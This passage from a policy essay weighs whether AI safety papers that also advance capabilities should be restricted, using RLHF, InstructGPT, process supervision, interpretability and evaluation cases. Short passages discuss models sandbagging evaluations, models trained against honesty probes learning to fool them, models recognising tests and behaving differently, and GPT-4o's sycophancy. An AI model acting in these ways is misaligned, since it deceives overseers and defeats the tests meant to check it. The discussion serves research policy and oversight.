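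Test scores also don't measure training efficiency. A method that halved the computing power needed for training but left every score unchanged would pass the comparison. Authors would therefore have to report how much computing power they needed to reach the same scores with and without the method.

Authors have much freedom in what they report. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often agree only weakly, so a team whose method fails on one can try another. The correlation with general capability can also depend on which score is used within a benchmark. R-Judge tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. Wang and colleagues found that its balanced accuracy, which credits correct decisions on both safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge, while the share of safe records judged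 correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher headline score on R-Judge than five of the 21 models tested.

Independent checks are rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers, but the survey gives a review body little reason to trust authors' own scores.

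The body could instead publish a fixed list of capability tests and have someone else run them. This needn't take much computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a top-end chip for their whole study, roughly 20 per model. The figure for open models is probably higher, since the average includes closed models, which run on their developers' computers. Authors would learn to avoid gains on the listed tests, so the body would need to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. It would also need access to the model, which a company might refuse.

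Jha and colleagues discuss the worry that models more aware of their situation might deliberately perform badly on evaluations. A method that made a model do this would appear to produce no capability gain.

### Safety properties that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave to others the properties that rise with capability, since more capable models will probably acquire them anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly argue that researchers who say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems needn't advance capability themselves, because the rest of the field will supply the models.

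Both arguments depend on capability continuing to advance. A review body that slowed it would also slow the safety improvements that come with it, giving safety researchers more reason to work on truthfulness or reliability directly. Some of that work would raise capability scores, and the body would have to decide how large a gain to accept. It could measure the 9 points that method B adds to capability, but it would still have to judge whether a 15-point gain in truthfulness justifies them.

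### Papers that measurement could settle

The comparison works best for a paper on a training method that anyone can apply to an existing model. If an independent tester found that method B raised scores on three capability tests by 6 to 12 points, its authors could hardly call the gain negligible. Finding no gain would be weaker evidence, because the method might still save computing power, work better on a larger model or be easy to adapt. A reviewer could clear a paper like method A's with reasonable confidence if tests at several model sizes showed no gain and a check of computing power showed no savings.

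Theoretical papers and many interpretability papers have no scores to compare, because they offer nothing to apply to a model. The research that inspired Hyena, for example, affected capability through other people's later ideas. A paper that presents a new benchmark also has no method to compare. It can report how closely the benchmark tracks capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, but reviewers can't tell from that how developers will use it. Reviewers would still have to write down an expected gain for all of these papers without being able to measure it.

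## Trying the test on alignment and interpretability papers

Reviewers have to predict what readers will do with a manuscript. For papers that appeared several years ago, part of the answer is known, so we can compare the verdict each test would have given with what happened next. Two of the cases below are training methods that their developers presented as alignment work, and the other two are lines of interpretability research that influenced the design of later models.

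### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This works well for a game that keeps score, but it is hard to write down a score for cleaning a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's judgements instead. Three processes run at the same time in their method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

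1. The system acts in a simulated world and tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network learns from these choices to predict how much reward a clip deserves.

The team assumed that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability exp(*R*₁)/(exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If *R*₁ is 2 and *R*₂ is 1, the probability is 73%. If people keep choosing clip 2, training raises its predicted reward relative to clip 1's.

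With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, even though nobody had written a score for backflips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost only about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

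A reviewer of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" in 2017 could have found both a safety motive and a capability motive in its introduction. Christiano and colleagues mentioned concerns about misalignment between human values and the goals of AI systems, and also wrote that removing the need for a hand-written reward function would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". But they had tested the method only on games and simulated robots, so a reviewer would have had to guess what it could do for language models. Its inventors didn't know either, and Christiano later recalled that their mid-2017 prototype with language models hadn't looked promising enough to scale up.

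### The same method on GPT-3

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's own. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

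Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the text provided, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

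The main training run for the large model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. They therefore thought spending on alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers set. A review body would probably call this a capability advance, because a developer could satisfy the same users with a far smaller model.

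A reviewer who used only standard benchmarks would have found little or no capability gain and cleared the paper. After RLHF, scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension, one of common sense and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the process. They also found that public benchmarks didn't resemble what people use models for, so the before-and-after comparison needs tests that do.

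### How much RLHF accelerated AI

OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. In early 2023, Christiano defended his initial work on RLHF. He wrote that before 2017 most researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in how the approach might fail in more capable systems. He developed the basic method so that people would start working on those failures. More ambitious alignment proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same components.

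He also thought others would have developed RLHF before long. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited most of its success to RLHF. The critic doubted that others were about to develop the method, since the only other laboratory with its own version was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that the free, convenient chat interface mattered more than RLHF, and that OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training the model on good sample dialogues.

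The commenters looked for a direct comparison between two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had found dialogues with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data, so the difference can't be credited to RLHF alone.

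The two sides were closer on the numbers than their first exchange suggested. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought the money would do three to five times as much harm as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by that factor gives three to ten weeks. These figures don't include the small chance the critic saw that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

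These are guesses, but they help show what a reviewer would have had to weigh. Another commenter argued that if someone else would soon have invented RLHF, Christiano's work had no net benefit for alignment either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. By that reasoning, if stopping the paper would have delayed RLHF by only a year, the body should count both a year of slower capability growth and a year of lost alignment research.

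### Rewarding each step of an answer

A student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer by a wrong method. Outcome supervision rewards a model for that answer, but process supervision rewards correct steps, so the model would lose credit for crossing out the sixes.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, compared process supervision with outcome supervision. The researchers trained reward models on the same solutions to mathematics problems, up to 200 per problem, and changed only the type of feedback. Process supervision did better at every quantity of data. Its advantage over checking only final answers may be exaggerated, because the problem set gives models unusually many chances to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. But it also beat a version of outcome supervision designed to avoid this weakness.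 *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that process supervision scored 78.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

OpenAI reasonably presented "Let's Verify Step by Step" as alignment work, since people can check a model's reasoning more easily if training has rewarded it for sound steps. But the main result was a better score in mathematics, a capability gain that a reviewer who tested for effect would have noticed at once.

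Other researchers had already compared process and outcome supervision in 2022, so the main additions were the larger experiment and PRM800K, a set of human judgements about individual steps. A reviewer concerned with usability might have released the finding and withheld PRM800K. That would have gained little time, because Math-Shepherd produced step labels without human annotators the same year PRM800K came out. It had a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counted how often the continuations reached the right answer. If 14 of 20 continuations succeed, for example, the step is probably sound.

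Later researchers openly used process supervision to make models more capable, as the title of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) shows. *LeanPRM* (2026) continues this work. It uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to label steps for training a model that judges proofs written in ordinary prose.

The connection with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is less well documented, and the best evidence for it is researchers' work histories. Lightman worked on MathGen, an OpenAI team that taught models to solve school competition problems. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, later interviewed him as one of the researchers behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Another researcher, Wei, told Scientific American that he was on MathGen when he worked on a model for the International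 Mathematical Olympiad.

It is reasonable to say that the 2023 paper and o1 came partly from the same people, but none of this establishes that OpenAI trained o1 with the paper's step-by-step rewards. In the Sequoia interview, Lightman's colleague Noam Brown said that the model followed years of research, much of which had not worked out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes process reward models, which learn to judge steps and can be fooled, from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final result. A developer could use the second method to train a model to reason without any step labels.

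OpenAI would have kept the knowledge even if the paper had been stopped. Lightman and his colleagues could have continued their work, while outside developers and safety researchers would have had to repeat the experiment.

### Induction heads and H3

A transformer has many attention heads, components that select which earlier words to use when the model predicts the next one. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described a type called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Okafor" and the model has just written "Inspector", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely.

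In December of that year, another group presented H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a design that replaces most of a transformer's attention with a state space model. Attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model keeps a running summary, so the work grows much more slowly. But a summary can lose details, such as which name came after "Inspector".

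*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* shows how the H3 team used Anthropic's work. The team studied associative recall, a task in which a model reads pairs such as "a 3, b 7, c 1", sees "b" again and has to answer "7". The team sketched how a small attention model could solve the task and credited the Anthropic paper for inspiring the sketch. The influence was substantive, because the team used a particular finding to work out what its own design had to do. The acknowledgement in the later Hyena paper is vaguer, thanking several groups for "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers".

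Even if a paper drew on a specific interpretability finding, that doesn't show that the finding advanced AI much. The H3 team might have identified the same problem without it, and a design that works in small models may not be worth using in large ones. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, commented under the case study that he knew of several papers that credited interpretability with a capability gain, but of no such gain that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The case study also considered H3 and Hyena unlikely to bring advanced AI much closer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) counts H3 as a clear case in which interpretability led to an improvement. Both views can be right, since H3 could be a better state space model and still have no effect on the most advanced systems.

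A reviewer would have had little reason to stop the Anthropic paper. It explained how existing models work and offered no method for building new ones, so it would not have met the sample criterion's first condition for restriction. A reviewer might have suspected that someone would use it to design a new architecture, but could hardly have predicted which one.

The H3 manuscript would have been much easier to judge, because it described the architecture and its efficiency gains. A body that reviews all AI papers can therefore clear a general finding and still stop a later capability paper based on it, but only if the group behind the later paper wants to publish.

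### Studies of attention

Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues that interpretability has improved models many times. One example is attention sinks, words or symbols that receive much of a model's attention although they carry little meaning. Another is register tokens, blank inputs that developers add to an image model. Researchers had noticed that such models were using background patches with little detail to store intermediate results, and the blank inputs provided a better place to store them.

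Potts also mentions positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each word stands in a text. Early versions handled long texts badly. Researchers studied what models had learned from them and designed replacements that helped make today's very long inputs possible. In comments under the case study, Chan said he thought few additions to neural network structure survive as models grow, but he listed better positional encodings among the exceptions. If Potts is right about how these were developed, interpretability contributed to at least one lasting capability advance.

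The disagreement is partly about definitions. Potts counts informal analysis, guided by intuition and trial and error, as interpretability. Chan and others in the discussion mostly mean mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal algorithms in detail. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Potts cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a way to see what different parts of an image network respond to and used it to build a state-of-the-art image classifier.

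An exemption for interpretability would have the same loophole as one for alignment if it used Potts's broad definition. If it used the narrow definition, a review body would have to decide how formal an analysis must be to count as interpretability.

### Verdicts on the five papers

These are the verdicts a reviewer would most likely reach with only the manuscript and earlier publications. The subject test here restricts papers about how to design or train models.

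| Test | RLHF, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Step-by-step rewards, 2023 | Induction heads, 2022 | Register tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Clear | Restrict |
| Purpose | Probably clear | Clear | Probably clear | Clear | Depends on the team |
| Effect on general capability | Clear, because it covers only games and robots | Restrict on users' preferences, clear on benchmarks | Restrict, because mathematics scores rise | Clear, because there is no method to measure | Clear, because it covers only images |
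| Added risk | Restrict only if the reviewer foresees wider use | Probably clear, because the method is public | Restrict the new result and the step labels | Clear | Clear |
| Usability | Withhold the detailed recipe | Withhold the detailed recipe | Withhold the step labels | Clear | Clear or restrict as a whole, because the idea is the recipe |
| Sample criterion | Clear | Clear, unless the gain counts as dramatic | Probably clear | Clear | Clear |

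The 2017 paper probably had the greatest influence on later AI products, yet a reviewer who applied the sample criterion would have cleared it. Only the rule on subject would reliably have stopped it, and that rule would also have stopped three of the other four papers. In 2017 a reviewer would have had too little evidence to justify a restriction. InstructGPT showed how much RLHF did for language models in 2022, but by then there was little left to withhold, because researchers had published the procedure it followed in 2019 and 2020 for narrower tasks, such as summarising text.

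### Whether to publish interpretability research

H3 caused some alarm among alignment researchers and led Marius Hobbhahn and Chan to examine in 2023 how interpretability could advance capabilities. They described three ways. A study might directly reveal a better design, or it might inspire someone else's, as with H3. Good tools might also let developers find faults in a model sooner and so try more ideas. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that whether to publish a finding depends on how much it helps alignment compared with capability. They thought basic insights into how networks function were riskier than methods of detecting something inside a model, and that another example of a known mechanism carried very little risk.

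They warned against relying on a good track record. Most findings have almost no effect and a few have a very large one, so a team that has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. They also suspected that interpretability had produced few capability gains because it wasn't yet good enough to be useful for anything, in which case the risk will grow as the field succeeds.

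Soares reached a similar view in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability and thought the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected researchers to find such insights before they understood models well enough to prevent a disaster, and he wanted them to stop publishing before that happened. He added that anyone campaigning for secrecy should first deal with the open publication of direct capability research.

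One commenter on Soares's post thought he underestimated the downside, because interpretability research also produces software, which improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Another commenter pointed out that if cautious researchers withdraw, the most advanced systems will come from people who see no danger in sharing.

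Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, would publish nearly everything. He considers the indirect effects of a finding too hard to predict and thinks that worrying about them paralyses newcomers. He finds it useful to ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. A reviewer could ask the same question as a quick first check. The induction heads paper would pass, while a paper that reported a trick for faster training without explaining why it works would fail.

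Both sides appeal to the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. Suppose there are 200 alignment researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and a new finding saves a month of work for 40 of the first group and 400 of the second. Capabilities researchers save ten times as many months in total, and people who favour secrecy focus on this comparison. But the finding helps 20% of alignment researchers and only 2% of capabilities researchers, so alignment gains more relative to its size. If the aim is to solve alignment before capabilities reach a dangerous level, the percentages are more informative, provided each field's remaining work is roughly proportional to its size. Many researchers think alignment needs more work than that, which would weaken the case for publication.

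A finding also doesn't necessarily help capabilities more than safety just because capabilities are easier to advance. One commenter on the H3 case study observed that a new way to do something adds little if many are already known, but can be extremely valuable if it is the first.

Ideas also may not spread easily. In a later argument about secrecy, an alignment researcher wrote that people who work on capabilities already have more ideas than they can test and ignore most of those they hear, but don't know which ones work. On this view, a reviewer should worry more about an experiment that confirms an idea on a large model than about a paragraph that speculates about it at the end of an interpretability paper.

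In a 2025 essay, Potts urges interpretability researchers to produce more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety", which suggests that the field may be changing in a way that makes review harder. Potts still hopes that interpretability will make AI safer, but could not point to a convincing success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. If more researchers follow Potts's advice, the small number of past capability gains will be a poor guide to future ones.

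### Interpretability as part of training

Developers can also use interpretability while training a model. For example, researchers could build a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model believes what it is saying. They could then reward the model whenever the probe rates its statements as honest. Nanda expected that combining interpretability with RLHF in this general way would easily improve both alignment and capabilities, but still considered it important to test.

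A paper on this method would cover both interpretability and training. If a before-and-after comparison showed a sharp rise in mathematics and programming scores, the reviewer could use the sample criterion to restrict the training recipe but approve the probe for publication, as long as readers could understand and check the probe without the recipe.

But the comparison would miss another danger. A model trained to satisfy the probe may learn to produce the internal activity that the probe looks for while still saying false things. A commenter on Christiano's defence of RLHF used a similar example and described such a model as fighting the people who try to understand it. Hobbhahn and Chan had a related worry that if developers train models against every published test for deception, the models may pass those tests and still deceive people in ways that nobody has thought to check. They wanted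 researchers to keep some tests in reserve. A body that restricts only capability advances could not withhold a probe on these grounds.

### AI agents that do alignment research

Some researchers hope that AI systems will eventually do much of the work on alignment. Another commenter on Christiano's defence was sceptical, because a system that automatically generates and checks ideas would be just as useful to reckless people.

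Suppose a team builds an agent that looks for ways to reduce a model's false statements. The agent proposes a change, writes the training code, runs the experiment and decides what to try next. After 400 experiments it finds a reward formula that works well. The team submits a paper that describes the formula, the agent and how the agent was trained.

The sample criterion covers methods for building models that can do programming or AI research, so the agent meets the first condition even if it can do nothing else. A leading developer could replace the goal "fewer false statements" with "the same scores for less computing power" and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. The reviewer could restrict the method for building the agent and still publish the formula, because readers can check the formula by training a model themselves.

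It would be harder to divide a paper whose main result was that the agent is good at alignment research. Readers would need the agent, or a full description of it, to check that claim. The sample criterion would then allow a restriction only if the capability gain was dramatic. An agent that could do months of research in a week would almost certainly meet that condition, so the body would withhold the most useful alignment tools from the public.

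Some alignment questions may require experiments on self-improvement. One commenter on Soares's post imagined researchers studying whether a system keeps its goals while it repeatedly improves itself. They could run the experiment in a small, closed environment, but anyone could use a successful self-improvement technique outside it. Another commenter thought a model might one day help interpretability researchers by analysing its own workings, and saw this as another possible route to self-improvement.

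A reviewer could at least find out how specialised an agent is. An independent tester could give it 20 alignment problems and 20 problems in making models cheaper or more capable, matched for difficulty and computing power. If the agent solved 14 of the first group and 3 of the second, its developers could fairly describe it as a tool for alignment. If it solved 14 of each, the reviewer should treat a paper on how to build it as a capabilities paper.

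## Trying the test on evaluation papers

Evaluation papers report what existing models can do, where they fail and sometimes how to get better work out of them. Developers can use all of this, but the papers don't change any model, so reviewers can't measure the effect by comparing a model before and after. Reviewers therefore need to treat evaluation separately.

The NSA similarly worried that foreign governments would read published cryptanalysis and replace their weak ciphers. Developers could likewise learn what to fix from a paper showing that models lose track of a task after a few hours. But the NSA could keep reading foreign messages as long as those governments didn't know about the weaknesses. The public doesn't benefit when a company misjudges its own model, because a company that underestimates a model is likely to take too few precautions.

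A developer can also retrain a model within months, while cipher machines stayed in use for decades. Retraining may make the model safer if it fixes flattery, or more capable if it fixes a tendency to lose track of long tasks. Users need the warning until the model is retrained. The NSA could quietly tell a few government departments to change their equipment, but nobody can confidentially warn everyone who uses leading AI systems, at least 700 million people every week according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The comparison with ciphers works better for models whose weights are public, because a developer can't recall the copies.

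### Benchmarks as training targets

A benchmark gives developers a goal and a quick way to measure progress. Suppose a company has 300 hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. It could reward a model for solving them, though 300 is few for training. It could also train ten versions of the model on different data, keep the one that solves the most problems, and repeat, which researchers call hill-climbing. This improves the model's mathematical ability if the problems are a good sample of mathematics, but the score can also rise without any such improvement if the company has only found a version that suits these particular problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, cites evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on specific benchmarks.

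FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how a developer can obtain a benchmark. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to write 300 of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns these problems and has the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch was to keep to itself. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about the arrangement. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced its record-setting model o3.

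Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and there is no public evidence that the company trained on it. But hill-climbing arguably wouldn't break such an agreement. The 50 held-back problems are a useful but weak check. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its score on those 50 has a standard error of about 6 points. Its score on the other 250 would have to be about 13 points higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

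In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update to the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The benchmark had 350 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and now has 338. Only twelve are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. Withholding test problems therefore doesn't necessarily keep them from developers, and here it gives one developer an advantage.

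Beth Barnes, who runs METR, doubts that benchmarks speed up the big companies much. She told 80,000 Hours that none of METR's published test sets had enough tasks to be worth training on directly, although companies could use them for hill-climbing. She also argued that if METR's evaluations were substantially accelerating these companies, METR should be able to sell them for very large sums. OpenAI did pay for FrontierMath and later commissioned harder problems, so at least one company thought good tests were worth buying. It may have wanted them as much for a convincing demonstration as for development.

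The public should want developers to hill-climb on some tests. A developer who uses a sycophancy test to choose between versions of a model may end up with one that flatters users less. A reviewer should therefore ask what a model gets better at when its developer pursues a high score.

### Elicitation methods that others can reuse

Evaluators try to find the most that a model can do, which they call eliciting its abilities. They vary the instructions, let it use tools such as web search, and build scaffolding, which is software that breaks up a task and keeps the model working on it. They may also let it try several times. If a model solves a programming task in 30% of attempts, and a test program can recognise a correct solution, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A company can use the same procedure in a product.

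McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which techniques such as scaffolding and step-by-step reasoning could each raise a model's benchmark score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model. For this reason, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities as potentially "sensitive to share". Yet in the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann ask evaluators to document their elicitation procedure, because results can depend heavily on it.

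Whether publication helps a leading company depends on what the company already knows. Barnes said METR's elicitation was usually about as good as the companies' own or a bit better, with no dramatic difference in either direction. Companies had more reason than METR to keep improving a technique that saved them money. She accepted that smaller developers might learn more from METR's work, and might try harder to automate their own research after reading it.

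METR was once much more cautious about publishing. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. An alignment researcher who had encouraged the group's work argued that it should eventually share much more, and guessed that the benefits of sharing information about models' abilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. The researcher called this a wild guess, and it concerned much weaker models.

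### Results that attract investment

METR's best-known result is its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a note by one of the original study's main authors, who estimated that the horizon had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, or doubled roughly every three and a half months. The author also thought that many readers overstated the precision of the measurements. Some mistook the horizon for the time a model can work on its own. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, so METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that it needed much longer ones.

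In the same month as the note, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, investors at Sequoia Capital, praised METR's tracking and called agents' performance on long tasks the exponential curve to bet on. Even assuming a longer doubling time of about seven months, they expected agents to handle a year of expert work by 2034. One person who had written a task for METR's test suite later regretted that kind of work, arguing that the chart was more useful to companies and investors than to the public.

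Sequoia's article shows that investors used the result, but not that they invested more because of it. Companies can show investors their own tests, and the growth in METR's first chart happened before METR published it. It is hard to say how much money would have gone elsewhere without the result.

Barnes makes a more general argument for publishing. Investment in capabilities and investment in safety both depend on how seriously people take AI, so it matters which responds more. Nobody has measured how much METR's results speed up either capabilities or safety work. Suppose developers would have reached a dangerous level of ability in 60 months, and the results shorten this to 57. If the results also raise the rate of safety work by 10%, safety researchers will get as much done in those 57 months as they would have in 62.7 months at the old rate. If the rate rises by only 2%, they will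 get less done than they would have in the original 60 months.

Secrecy also affects how companies compete. In one mathematical model of a race between developers, hiding their abilities from one another was more dangerous than revealing them, unless extra investment in capability was very likely to decide who won. Some people think AI is that kind of race, so the model doesn't settle whether secrecy between AI companies is more dangerous than openness.

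A reviewer who applied the sample criterion would clear METR's chart, because a result is not a method for building or running a model. A review body that wanted to prevent excitement about AI would need a different criterion, which it could use to suppress almost any impressive finding.

### What is lost when evaluators can't publish

Many plans for governing AI depend on evaluations. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy notes that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that "if-then" commitments work only if evaluations are accurate. A company might promise, for example, to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could give such help.

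Most such risk management is still voluntary, so without outside publications the public would depend largely on what developers report about themselves. McCaslin and colleagues report that some companies have tested only versions with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone got past them. They also report that others have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, or have left out the human scores that readers need for comparison. An honest developer can also miss a fault. Casper and Mindermann cite OpenAI's failure to detect GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy before release.

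Cases from other industries show why self-reporting calls for caution. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. A customer who wants to use an AI agent for accounting also needs outside tests, for the more ordinary reason that agents tend to be less reliable in practice than their benchmark scores suggest.

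Researchers who build safeguards and the review body itself would also lose information. Reviewers need good capability tests to decide whether a training method gives a significant capability gain, and those tests come from the field whose papers they would be holding back. Even a temporary hold does harm, because a company may have replaced the model by the time the result appears.

### Which parts to publish

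A reviewer can avoid most of these losses by judging each part of a paper separately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* offers four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted people, and delayed release.

Suppose an independent group tests whether a model can do AI research. It writes 120 tasks, each with a program that scores the answer. With simple instructions the model succeeds at 22% of them, and with scaffolding that the group spent two months building it succeeds at 41%. Along the way the group finds a method of getting past the model's safeguards. The paper could be divided like this:

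| Part | What it reveals | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Result | How capable the model is | Publish both scores with their margins of error. |
| Method | What the group tested and how it scored the answers | Publish, including the number of tasks and the human scores. |
| Test items | Goals that a developer can train towards | Publish a few typical tasks and keep the rest private until the benchmark is out of date. |
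| Elicitation details | How to get more work out of a model | Publish, unless the gain is dramatic. In that case, describe the techniques in general and share the scaffolding with vetted researchers. |
| Code | Anything from simple statistics to a complete training environment | Publish the analysis. Treat the scaffolding as elicitation details and the scoring programs as test items. |
| Ways past safeguards | How to misuse the model | Report that the group succeeded and how much effort it took. Send the details to the developer and a government institute. |

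The group should publish the 41% score, even though developers will learn from it that better scaffolding is worth having. A regulator who saw only the 22% score would underestimate the model. The regulator also needs the margin of error on the higher score, which is about 9 points either way with 120 tasks.

A review body would rarely have to order evaluators to withhold test items, because they have their own reasons to do so. Once developers have trained on a benchmark, its scores no longer mean much. Published tasks may also end up in a model's training data, and the model could then recognise them as a test and behave differently. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one example from each evaluation, and allow evaluators to black out the dangerous parts as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is.

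Keeping items private makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could have checked only the twelve public FrontierMath problems, but errors affected 42% of the whole set. An independent checker with full access would help. Testing also exposes the items, because a group that tests a company's model on the company's own computers has to send the company the questions. Casper and Mindermann describe a possible setup in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs. Until such systems are common, evaluators could at least refuse to give one developer solutions to the test problems that its competitors can't have.

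Elicitation details are the hardest part to judge under the sample criterion. Scaffolding is a method for running a general-purpose model, so it meets the first condition for restriction. Whether it gives a leading developer a significant gain depends on what that developer can already do, which a reviewer can sometimes learn from the developer's own report. If the developer got 40% on similar tasks with its own scaffolding, the group's version adds almost nothing. If the developer got 20%, the gain may be significant. But readers also need the scaffolding to check a safety result, so the reviewer could restrict it only if the gain was dramatic.

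Private sharing needs someone trustworthy to receive the material. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about them in the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes. Readers still couldn't repeat the test, but they would know that someone other than the developer had looked at how it was done.

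An evaluation paper can also contain a developer's secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies give evaluators non-public information about training data, safeguards and internal tests, and in some cases the design of the scaffolding. Evaluators can use this information to judge more accurately what a model might be able to do. If they published the company's training recipe or agent design, the reviewer should judge that passage by the same criteria as a capability paper and clear the test result separately.

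## Choosing reviewers and estimating their errors

The sample criterion requires a reviewer to write down how much a paper would help a leading developer. Suppose a university group submits a new way of choosing training data that reaches the same test scores with 15% less computing power on models with one billion weights. To judge the effect on frontier models, the reviewer needs to know whether the saving holds in a model a hundred times larger, whether the leading developers already choose their data as well or better, and whether the method works alongside the rest of their training. None of this is in the manuscript, and most of the people who know it work for the companies that train the largest models.

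Biologists have had a similar difficulty with "dual-use" research, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) argues that reviewers need both the competence to assess an experiment and information about what possible attackers want and can do. Practising scientists often lack that information. An AI review body can get it more easily, because it knows which companies would gain most from a capability paper and can ask them.

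### Laboratory staff, academics and officials

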